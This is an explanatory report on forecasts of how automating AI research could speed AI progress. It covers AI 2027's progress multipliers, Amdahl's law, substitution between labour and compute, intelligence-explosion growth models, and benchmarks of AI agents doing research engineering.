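Even an AI that did all of a company's coding would speed up the company's research by much less than it sped up the coding, because experiments take time to run and someone has to choose them. A system that automates only part of the research could change the pace of AI progress a little or a lot, depending on how much these steps limit the gain from faster coding.

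### What the progress multiplier counts

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the progress multiplier by comparing two versions of the same company. One uses AI normally. In the other, researchers may not use any AI from after 2024 to speed up their work. If the second company needs N weeks to make as much software progress as the first makes in one, the multiplier is N. These are calendar weeks, so they include the time experiments take.

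The unaided company can still use AI to generate training data, and it can run experiments on AI systems, since there would be little AI research without such experiments. But AI cannot suggest experiments, choose between them or write their code. The company also has as many human researchers as past hiring trends would have given it, even if the real company has stopped hiring because AI does the work. The comparison therefore becomes more hypothetical every year, as fewer people remember how research went without AI.

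Neither company may add more than about 1% to its computing power, so the multiplier leaves out progress from compute. If software contributes a share *s* of AI progress and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, a multiplier of *m* speeds up overall progress by a factor of

1 + s(m − 1)

If software and compute each contribute half of AI progress, a multiplier of 1.5 on software progress makes overall progress 1.25 times as fast, and a multiplier of 10 makes it 5.5 times as fast. If software's share is only 41%, as the growth rates in the *International AI Safety Report* imply, a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress 4.7 times as fast.

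### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. If coding takes up a share *f* of research time and becomes *k* times as fast, research becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

times as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and half of that is coding. If coding becomes 100 times as fast, it takes half a day instead of 50 days. The other 50 days stay the same, so the project takes 50.5 days and research is only about twice as fast. Instant coding would hardly improve on this.

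Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would speed up coding roughly a hundredfold. A factor of 30 comes from the definition of a superhuman coder, and the rest comes from having far more coders, all as good as the company's best. They nevertheless give this AI a research multiplier of only 5. To reach 5 from saved time alone, coding would have to take up about 81% of research time, with the rest going to planning, waiting and interpreting results.

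Faster coding might not even double the pace of research at a large company. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiments. If the chips are already busy day and night, writing code faster only makes the queue of experiments longer. To speed up research, the company has to learn more from each hour of computing.

### How AI 2027 reaches a multiplier of 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate five effects of a superhuman coder and multiply them:

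| Effect | Estimated range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the best project | 1.5 to 3 | 2.1 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 |
| Richer experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Less diversity among the coders | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 |
| All five together | 3.4 to 10 | 5.8 |

The midpoints are geometric means, and before rounding they multiply to the same total of 5.8 that the two forecasters got from a simulation.

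The largest effect comes from moving chips between teams. Suppose the best team normally gets a fifth of the company's compute. Giving it all the compute would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote its next experiment. With a superhuman coder, the next experiment is ready almost as soon as the last one ends. The team can then use all the chips and work about five times as fast. The company as a whole gains less than that, since its other teams have to wait.

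Abundant coding labour also helps a company run experiments at a smaller scale and shift towards research that needs little compute, such as building elaborate scaffolds. It reduces waste because AI can look for bugs before each run and then monitor it, whereas in 2025 companies commonly left even medium-sized experiments running overnight with nobody watching. Companies can also run richer experiments, which test several variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations. However, copies of one AI may share blind spots that a varied group of engineers would not.

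Fast coding makes it possible to reorganise research, and most of the gain comes from that reorganisation. None of the five effects is simply the hours of coding saved. A company that kept its usual division of compute between teams would lose the first effect, and the total would fall from 5.8 to about 2.8.

The range of 3.4 to 10 is also too narrow if the forecasters erred in the same direction in every row, since the low ends of the five ranges multiply to 1.9 and the high ends to 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland say their real uncertainty is wider than the simulation's. They considered reasons to go higher, such as the AI's help in choosing experiments and building training tasks, and reasons to go lower, then settled on 5, which they call "just a guess".

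### From 5 to 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland went lower partly because the same approach gives an implausible result for a superhuman AI researcher, which also chooses the experiments. They listed seven further effects, including a factor of 2 to 8 from putting far more thought into each choice and 1.5 to 5 from better judgement. Multiplying these by the superhuman coder's 5 gave 417, with a range from 130 to 1,900. They decided that this "feels too high" and used two other methods instead.

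The second method starts with a hypothetical company whose researchers all work 30 times as fast but have no extra chips, so they have a thirtieth of the usual compute for what would normally be an hour of work. To estimate how much this would slow them down, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers on Slack how fast their work would go with a tenth of the compute. The median answer was 60% of normal speed, with a range of 20% to 100%. The forecasters lowered this to 40%, because leading companies' research probably needs more compute, and then extrapolated to about 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. The company's research would therefore go about 7 times as fast as normal (30 × 0.22).

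A larger Twitter poll, with 185 responses, asked about having ten times more compute. The median answer was a speed-up of between 1.2 and 2 times. This suggests compute did not severely constrain the respondents, but probably few of them worked at leading AI companies. The poll also did not ask about losing compute, which could have a different effect.

The estimate of 7 depends heavily on the Slack poll. If each tenfold cut in compute slows research by the same factor, the median answer of 60% implies a company 14 times as fast. The lowest answer implies one about 3 times as fast, and the highest implies 30 times. The estimate is very uncertain because it relies on six people's guesses and a later adjustment that none of them made.

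Three more steps lead from 7 to the final figure:

- Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by 3, an estimate that came from brainstorming what they could do.
- Making everyone as good as the company's best researcher multiplies it by 2.5.
- The lack of diversity roughly halves it.

The result is 26, with a range from 8 to 139. The factor of 2.5 comes from asking eight current or former OpenAI or Google DeepMind employees, all friends of the forecasters. Their median answer was that a company with only its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one with only its median researchers. Real companies have a mixture, so Kokotajlo and Lifland counted only half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, which gives √6.25 = 2.5.

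For the third method, Kokotajlo and Lifland used an earlier survey, from March 2024, of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Respondents estimated how much faster AI would advance if every employee had 30 AI copies, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because the question covered all AI progress and not just software, then multiplied it by 2.5 to account for better researchers, and got 24.

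They were surprised that the second and third methods agreed so closely, and chose 25. But both methods include the same factor of 2.5 from eight people, so they are not independent. Without that factor, each method gives about 10, which is still close agreement for estimates that each have more than a tenfold range.

The survey of five employees also provides a rare check on the method of multiplying effects. The employees estimated the separate gains from changes such as debugging experiments in advance and running smaller ones. These estimates multiplied to 14, nearly three times their direct estimate of 5 for the overall speed-up. One likely reason is that the gains overlap, since a company that has already shrunk an experiment saves less by stopping it early. If the superhuman coder's list has a similar bias, its multiplier would be between 2 and 3 instead of 5.

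Breaking a forecast down in this way still helps show where people disagree. Someone who expects a multiplier of 2 can say which row of the table is wrong, and a company could test some of the rows now, for example by giving one team all of the company's chips for a week. But the untested rows are still guesses, and listing more effects can easily raise the estimate without adding evidence.

### Multipliers for intermediate systems

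For the systems between those of early 2025 and the superhuman coder, Lifland and Jurkovic had almost nothing to go on, so they interpolated. They meant the gain from AI, which is the multiplier minus 1, to grow by a constant percentage with each month of progress at the 2024 pace. In their example the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5, so the gain rises from 0.1 to 7.5, or 75-fold. Halfway there, it should have risen by a factor of √75:

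1 + 0.1 × √75 = 1.87

The bug in their code was that it left out the subtraction and applied constant growth to the whole multiplier:

1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06

| Progress towards a superhuman coder | Intended multiplier | Multiplier in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| A quarter of the way | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| Halfway | 1.87 | 3.06 |
| Three quarters of the way | 3.55 | 5.10 |
| Superhuman coder | 8.50 | 8.50 |

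The error therefore affected only the intermediate systems, and it more than doubled the gain at the halfway point. Even the intended formula was a choice. A straight line between the same two endpoints would give 4.8 at the halfway point, and no measurements from 2025 could show which curve was right.

When the AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025, the forecast date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's median settings moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of that delay come from weaker effects of automation before that milestone. The bug explains only half of the drop in the intermediate multipliers. The other half comes from the old interpolation, which was more optimistic than the new method even without the bug. The new model also includes diminishing returns, which the old one ignored.

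Adding experiment compute to the model accounts for another year of the delay. The old model treated labour as the only input to software progress, so it could not represent coders waiting for chips. Slower projected growth in compute and staff adds about a year, and so do updated estimates, mostly of time horizons. The group says these improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. The multipliers are therefore lower because the group corrected its earlier reasoning, not because it found that AI helps researchers less than expected.

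### The bet against Amdahl's law

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated an objection based on Amdahl's law: if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can't become more than ten times as fast. They replied by imagining an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out. Even if carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, the AI could more than double progress, because each experiment would teach the researchers more.

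In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the blogger Steve Newman argues that AI development consists of many activities, including cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and that doing one of them brilliantly can't always make up for the others. He also considers choosing experiments well an advanced skill, which he expects AI to acquire long after it can carry them out. In a comment he gave the example of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is no help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays as slow as before, and progress can be at most 100 times as fast. That is below the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 in the AI 2027 supplement for the scenario's most advanced systems.

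In the discussion that followed, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the milestones rule out such leftover tasks by definition, because a superhuman AI researcher has to outperform people at any task that would otherwise hold up the research. Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But he added that AI may take longer to meet such a broad definition. The date of 2027 is therefore harder to defend under this definition, although the multiplier of 25 is easier to defend.

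It gives less support to the multiplier of 5. A superhuman coder only has to excel at engineering, so people still do the rest of the work at their own speed, which limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law).

Lifland replied that Newman's objection was more sophisticated than the one the supplement had addressed, but he disagreed about the order in which AI would acquire skills. A coding task that takes a few hours is easy to check, but a project that takes months is often vague, and its intermediate steps can be as hard to judge as research. Lifland therefore expects that an AI trained to handle such projects will already have much of the judgement that research needs. He also regards research taste as a fairly general skill that multiplies the value of everything else, rather than one activity among many.

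In METR's November 2026 results, AI was much better at engineering than at designing useful tests, which is closer to Newman's order. This doesn't refute Lifland, whose argument is about projects that take months.

Newman still doubted that AI could speed up research so much with nearly fixed supplies of compute, data and human experts. One participant in the discussion suggested imagining research in pure mathematics, which needs almost no compute. A billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times as fast, would surely make progress more than 1,000 times as fast. If AI research can't speed up similarly, the most likely reason is that it needs experiments.

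### Can labour replace experiment compute?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips. If it is below 1, labour and chips are complements, and progress approaches a ceiling no matter how many researchers a company adds.

Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, works through the consequences in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The standard formula for the speed of progress is

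Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is compute and L is labour, both measured relative to today, and each has a weight of one half. With K fixed at 1 and σ below 1, the formula's result approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ) as L grows. The last column of the table is for 900 times as much labour, which a company would have with 30 times as many researchers working 30 times as fast.

| σ | ρ | Ceiling on speed | Speed with 900 times the labour |
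|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 | 17 |
| 1 | 0 | None | 30 |

Small differences in σ change the ceiling enormously. They have less effect on the speed that 900 times the labour would give, but a multiplier of 25 still requires σ to be close to 1, unless the AIs' better judgement adds a great deal.

Epoch AI had used a figure of about 0.7, taken from American manufacturing, to argue that limited compute would soon stop a software-driven acceleration. Forethought gives several reasons why factories are a poor guide. Manufacturing studies usually cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, because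 companies find new ways to use whatever is plentiful, and AI might reorganise research in weeks. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. The objections to the factory data are strong, but he bases his own range on conversations with AI researchers and on reasoning about smaller experiments, better designs and early stopping. Kokotajlo and Lifland list largely the same ideas, so his estimate adds little independent support for their multipliers.

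In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more companies increase their compute per employee in response to such a change, the easier it must be to replace one with the other.

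Their first calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute. Their second gave −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The first calculation counts raw computing power as the input. The second counts near-frontier experiments, meaning those close in size to the company's largest training runs, on the theory that researchers can't learn enough about large models from small experiments. The same history can support both answers. Suppose that the price of compute falls tenfold, wages stay the same, and both the largest training run and the research compute per employee grow 1,000-fold. In terms of raw compute, a tenfold fall in price led to a 1,000-fold increase in use per employee, so σ is 3.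 But a near-frontier experiment now costs 100 times as much, and the company still runs as many of them per employee as before. Its use of these experiments didn't respond to the price at all, so σ is 0.

It is hard to choose between these results, partly because the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ, but a ratio that changed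 over the decade would.

The first estimate is fragile too. It falls from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing 1, when compute prices are calculated differently. The second stays near or below zero in all the variations, but this isn't very reassuring because the estimate depends on the assumed ratio. Davidson raises a further problem for the second estimate. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen sharply over ten years. If such experiments were the main constraint, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

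*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the evidence on substitution inconclusive. It also describes a way to estimate small speed-ups without knowing σ. If a company divides its budget efficiently, a 1% increase in one input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. On that figure, making researchers 50% more productive would raise research effort by about 14% (1.5^(1/3) − 1).

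This is almost exactly what Lifland and Jurkovic assumed when they converted a 50% gain in productivity into 15% faster software progress. The match may be partly luck, since the cost of training a model is not the same as a company's whole research budget. The method also fails for large changes, because the shares shift as labour becomes abundant. It supports modest multipliers for early intermediate systems but gives no evidence on whether a superhuman coder's multiplier would be 2 or 5.

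A newer theoretical paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models how AI labour replaces human labour in research but leaves the limits from experiment compute to later work. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they suggest using AI agents as the labour or, cheaper still, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

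## Whether faster research would keep accelerating

A progress multiplier describes the speed of research at one moment. If AI speeds up research, better AI arrives sooner and can speed up research again. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more effort. If the gain from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty, there could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more chips.

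*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, also describes feedback loops through hardware, in which AI designs better chips and helps produce more of them. Those loops are slower, so forecasters who expect a sudden acceleration focus mostly on software.

### The threshold for acceleration

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, model the loop with an equation that economists use for innovation:

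dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the rate at which software quality, A, improves over time, t. E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ sets how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A takes the same researchers twice as long as the one before.

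Once AI does all the research, better software also means more researchers. If A doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller. Researchers usually state the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the threshold at r = 1. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles when research labour doubles.

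Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The middle column of the table uses Chan and colleagues' values, and the last column uses a lower λ for comparison. Both columns start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how long better software alone has recently taken to double training efficiency.

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| λ and β | 1.40 and 1.01 | 0.75 and 1.01 |
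| r | 1.39 | 0.74 |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 5.4 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 6.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 9.3 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 19 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 93 months |

After nine doublings, software is 512 times as good in both cases. By then, progress has sped up to more than ten times its starting speed in the case above the threshold and slowed to about a fifth of it in the case below.

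If the accelerating case continued, software would become infinitely good after about 19 months. Nobody expects this, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

The λ value of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. The threshold depends only on the ratio r, but how fast progress accelerates depends on λ and β separately. With the same r and a λ of 0.5, a tenfold acceleration would take more than three and a half years instead of about one and a half.

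However, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump when AI first takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models. Even if r were below 1, such a workforce would immediately speed up research, although the compute available for experiments would limit the gain, and progress would then gradually slow.

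The threshold is higher for an intermediate system because people still do part of the research, so doubling the AI's efficiency less than doubles the total labour. Suppose this doubling multiplies labour by 2^φ, where φ is less than 1. Progress then accelerates only if φλ is larger than β, which means r must be larger than 1/φ. If φ is one half, r has to be above 2. An intermediate system could therefore make research much faster without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains so far have not reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

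### Estimates of r and of the limits

Chan and colleagues took their values of r from Ho and Whitfill, who estimated it from the history of three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But two of the three 90% ranges include values below 1, and the widest goes from 0.38 to 2.71.

The estimates could be too high because computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from larger computers, or from ideas such as the transformer that help much more at large scale. The estimates could also be too low, because they mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training. And if no number of mediocre researchers can replace a great one, more capable AI adds more to research than a count of researchers shows. The count is also crude, since Ho and Whitfill measured labour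 by the number of people who published papers in each subfield.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, had already concluded from a similar model that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Both are also co-authors of Chan's later paper, so it is not an independent confirmation.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then asked how far such an explosion would go. The answer depends on the initial speed-up from automation, r, how much adding parallel workers helps, and how far today's software is from the best possible. Forethought, which published the paper, gives a probability of about 60% that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten.

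These are years of total progress at recent rates, from compute and software together. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, three years of progress multiply it by about 3,400, and ten years multiply it by nearly 600 billion. The ten-year gain is possible only if software can still improve enormously. Epoch AI's economic model GATE assumed that software could become at most 10,000 times as efficient as today, while Davidson's 2023 model allowed a trillion-fold gain.

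Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the exact numbers. They describe their estimates of the limits, which are based mainly on interviews, as "especially speculative". When a reader objected that their range was too narrow, one of them agreed that a wider range would be fair. A wider range would also make very large explosions more likely.

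Even a very fast acceleration would end quickly if the limits on further progress were close. In the AI Futures Project's example, research moves 100 times faster and training cost can be halved only five to ten more times. Those halvings would take 18 to 37 days in total.

### How AI 2027 turns years into months

Kokotajlo and Lifland built the scenario's takeoff model around milestones instead of a single growth equation. They first estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help. For this estimate, they assumed that the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed, and that no training run used more compute than the superhuman coder's did. The model then speeds up the work by the progress multiplier, which rises as the work advances.

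They estimated that people would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, unless the first superhuman coder already had the necessary skills. If the company only had to build new training tasks, they expected one to four years. If the new training also took much more compute, or if AI needed a scientific advance, they expected two to fifteen years. These estimates are guesses, although for the last case they pointed out that game-playing AI had overcome many comparable obstacles in about a decade.

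The multiplier rises from 5 to 25 over this step. If it grows by the same percentage with each human-only year of work, the four years of work take about 2, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.6 months, for a total of 4.8 months, or 0.4 years. The model's median is lower, at 0.3 years, because the step takes no time in 15% of the simulations. Four professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years.

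| Step | Human-only years (80% range) | Multiplier | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

The human-only times grow because the model includes diminishing returns, but the multipliers grow faster. To get the 19 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the world would have done about ten years' worth of research by the time AI matched a company's median researcher. Five more years would produce a superhuman AI researcher, making the total 1.5 times as large. They defined the next step as twice as big, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to about 34. If the first step took ten years instead of five,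 the second would take 60 by the same method.

These assumptions imply an r of about 4, while Davidson estimated 2 in 2022 and 1.2 later. Davidson mostly measured efficiency, meaning how much less compute newer algorithms need to match an older model. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that this undervalues abilities that older algorithms might never have reached. In their example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. Davidson had doubled r to allow for new abilities, but they thought this was too little. Their argument is reasonable, but no measurement shows how large the allowance should be, and research would accelerate far more sharply with an r of 4 than with an r of 1.2.

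### Coding, research taste and full automation

The AI Futures Project replaced this model in December 2025 with one that has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all the coding, becoming an "automated coder". In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, and AI can then do all the research. In the third, AI improves itself without human help until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The same formulas apply throughout, but different inputs become important.

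In the model, progress depends on how many experiments the company completes and how much it learns from each. Coding labour and experiment compute determine the number of experiments, and research taste determines how much the company learns from each.

The gains from adding coding labour shrink because neither coders nor chips can fully replace the other. A simplified calculation illustrates this, using the group's median assumption about how easily labour replaces compute, giving the two equal weight and keeping compute fixed. The first tenfold increase in coding labour makes research 2.9 times as fast. The second multiplies that speed by 2.3, the third by 2.0 and the fourth by 1.7. Even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 87 times as fast, though the group is very unsure of this ceiling and gives it a 90% range of 2 to 201.

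Better research taste makes every experiment more valuable, so it still helps when chips are scarce. Suppose taste doubles m times whenever effective compute doubles. With compute and coding held constant, the growth rate of software quality is proportional to A^(m−β). This is the earlier equation with m in place of λ, so taste alone can sustain an acceleration if m is larger than β, meaning that AI's judgement improves faster than good ideas become scarce.

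With Lifland's median settings, each doubling of the progress multiplier would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved. In 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

Progress can still be fast without this effect, because compute keeps growing and better coding continues to help a little. The median simulation takes about five years to get from an automated coder to superintelligence. Lifland gives a 60% chance that this transition takes less than three years, compared with 43% in the model. His estimate is higher partly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips and the shift towards research that needs less compute.

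The model's result depends heavily on how quickly AI acquires research taste. The group had no direct measurements of this in 2025, so it looked at how quickly AI had gone from ordinary to expert human performance on other skills. In mid-2026 Lifland raised his estimate slightly after seeing results from an unpublished test of research taste by P-Zero Research.

### The time it takes to train a new model

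In the December model, AI systems benefited from better algorithms as soon as somebody discovered them. In practice, a company usually has to train a new AI system first. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project began to simulate the leading company's training runs, so that most software improvements take effect only after training. This change made the forecast transition to superintelligence somewhat slower and reduced the chance of a very fast one.

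Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, suspects there are other delays of this kind that nobody has included. To allow for them, he assigns a 25% chance that getting from an automated coder to AI at the level of top experts would take at least six months, however capable the AI is.

Chan and colleagues say that leading training runs can take three months or more. In the accelerating case above, the third doubling already takes less than three months. Several doublings could still happen during one training run, but the AI systems doing the research would not yet benefit from them.

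A company can shorten the delay by continuing to improve an existing model instead of starting again, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made training more efficient, so training runs could also become shorter as software improves. It is unclear how much either approach could reduce the delay.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the kind of explosion that is possible depends on the generation time, which is the time needed to get from one AI system to its improved successor. If the generation time never falls below three months, there are at most four generations a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it could not reach infinity in a finite time, no matter how much each generation improved on the last.

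Progress could reach infinity only if generation times shrank so quickly that infinitely many generations fitted into a finite period. For example, if the first generation took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, all of them would be finished within four years. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, because every useful improvement takes some minimum time.

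He finds it more plausible that growth will speed up as AI takes over the research and generations become shorter. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth will be exponential again, but much faster than before, and it will level off as the possible improvements run out. Suppose generations start at three months, each is 10% shorter than the last, and none can take less than a week. The acceleration then lasts a little over two years. By the end, the company goes through 52 generations a year instead of four, so progress is 13 times as fast if each generation brings the same percentage improvement.

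### Experiments, data and tasks that AI cannot do

The need for large experiments may be a more serious obstacle than training time. Chan and colleagues accept that the limited data appear to rule out a software intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They base this on Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which extra researchers cannot make up for a lack of large experiments.

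More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem by themselves. They let researchers repeat past experiments with less computing power, but they also make the best models better, and researchers then have to experiment on those better models. With the same chips, a company can run no more experiments on the new models than it could previously run on the old ones.

Faster research might keep accelerating if small experiments are informative enough. Researchers can already use very small training runs to predict how well much larger ones will do, and AI could find better ways to make such predictions. But some methods help only at large scale, and researchers don't know how much of AI research depends on them.

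A shortage of data could also slow progress. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. People may also have little to teach an AI that is already better than they are. Companies have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and coding with reinforcement learning.

AI research suits this method fairly well because an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. Biology suits it less well because many answers come from slow and expensive laboratory work. If research accelerates, AI could therefore improve much faster at AI research than at medicine.

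Tasks that AI cannot do would hold back research more as other tasks sped up. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, which finds that an explosion is possible in theory despite such tasks if AI automates research quickly enough. But that paper's model includes progress in chips as well as software, so it gives less support for an explosion through software alone. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would slow the rest.

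### What growth models can establish

In models of this kind, research can accelerate despite diminishing returns, and the outcome depends on a few quantities such as r and the generation time. Nobody has observed AI research after automation, so it is unknown whether the models' assumptions hold there. Economists have tested the underlying equations on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in these forecasts.

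Ord adds that measurements over a limited period cannot prove that growth will continue in the same way. Suppose AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. That would be faster than exponential, and under the usual equation capability would become infinite on a definite date. But the same figures also fit a curve on which the growth rate rises by ten percentage points every month, and on that curve capability always stays finite. Measurements of r are still useful evidence, but if r is close to 1, a small error could change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

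It is also unclear what A should measure. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. METR's time horizon has a related problem. It could become infinite for an AI that never failed at the kinds of task in the benchmark, even if that AI lacked abilities the benchmark does not test.

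Companies could supply some of the missing evidence. Chan and colleagues want them to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would allow better estimates of r. Ord suggests that they also report their generation times.

Research could become dangerously fast even if it did not keep accelerating. Ord gives the example of AI that makes progress ten times as fast and then stays at that speed. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of AI progress at the previous pace.

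## Experiments in which AI systems do AI research

Models of how AI could accelerate research depend on an estimate of how well AI can do research, and the most direct way to get one is to give AI systems research tasks. Since 2024 several groups have tried this, with tasks ranging from speeding up a given program to writing a publishable paper that answers an open question.

### Engineering tasks with a fixed score

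METR published RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts at research engineering. Its seven tasks include writing a faster kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics chip) and fine-tuning a small language model. Each task comes with a working but mediocre solution, which scores 0. METR's own strong solution scores 1, and better solutions score above 1.

For comparison, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The agents worked faster, and when both had two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as people. People gained more from extra time. They were slightly ahead with eight hours, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. On one task, two AI models each found a kernel that beat those of all nine experts who tried it.

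RE-Bench is now mostly history, since the leading models' 50% time horizons passed eight hours in early 2026.

Anthropic runs a similar test on each new Claude model, giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how slow the original code was, so real training would not become 52 times as fast. It also gives no figure for what a person could do in several days, and on RE-Bench extra time was what helped people most.

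CORE-Bench, another benchmark from 2024, tests whether AI can reproduce a paper's published results by rerunning the analysis with the original code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing results helps researchers who want to build on someone else's method, but in these tasks somebody has already chosen the experiment and the right answer is known.

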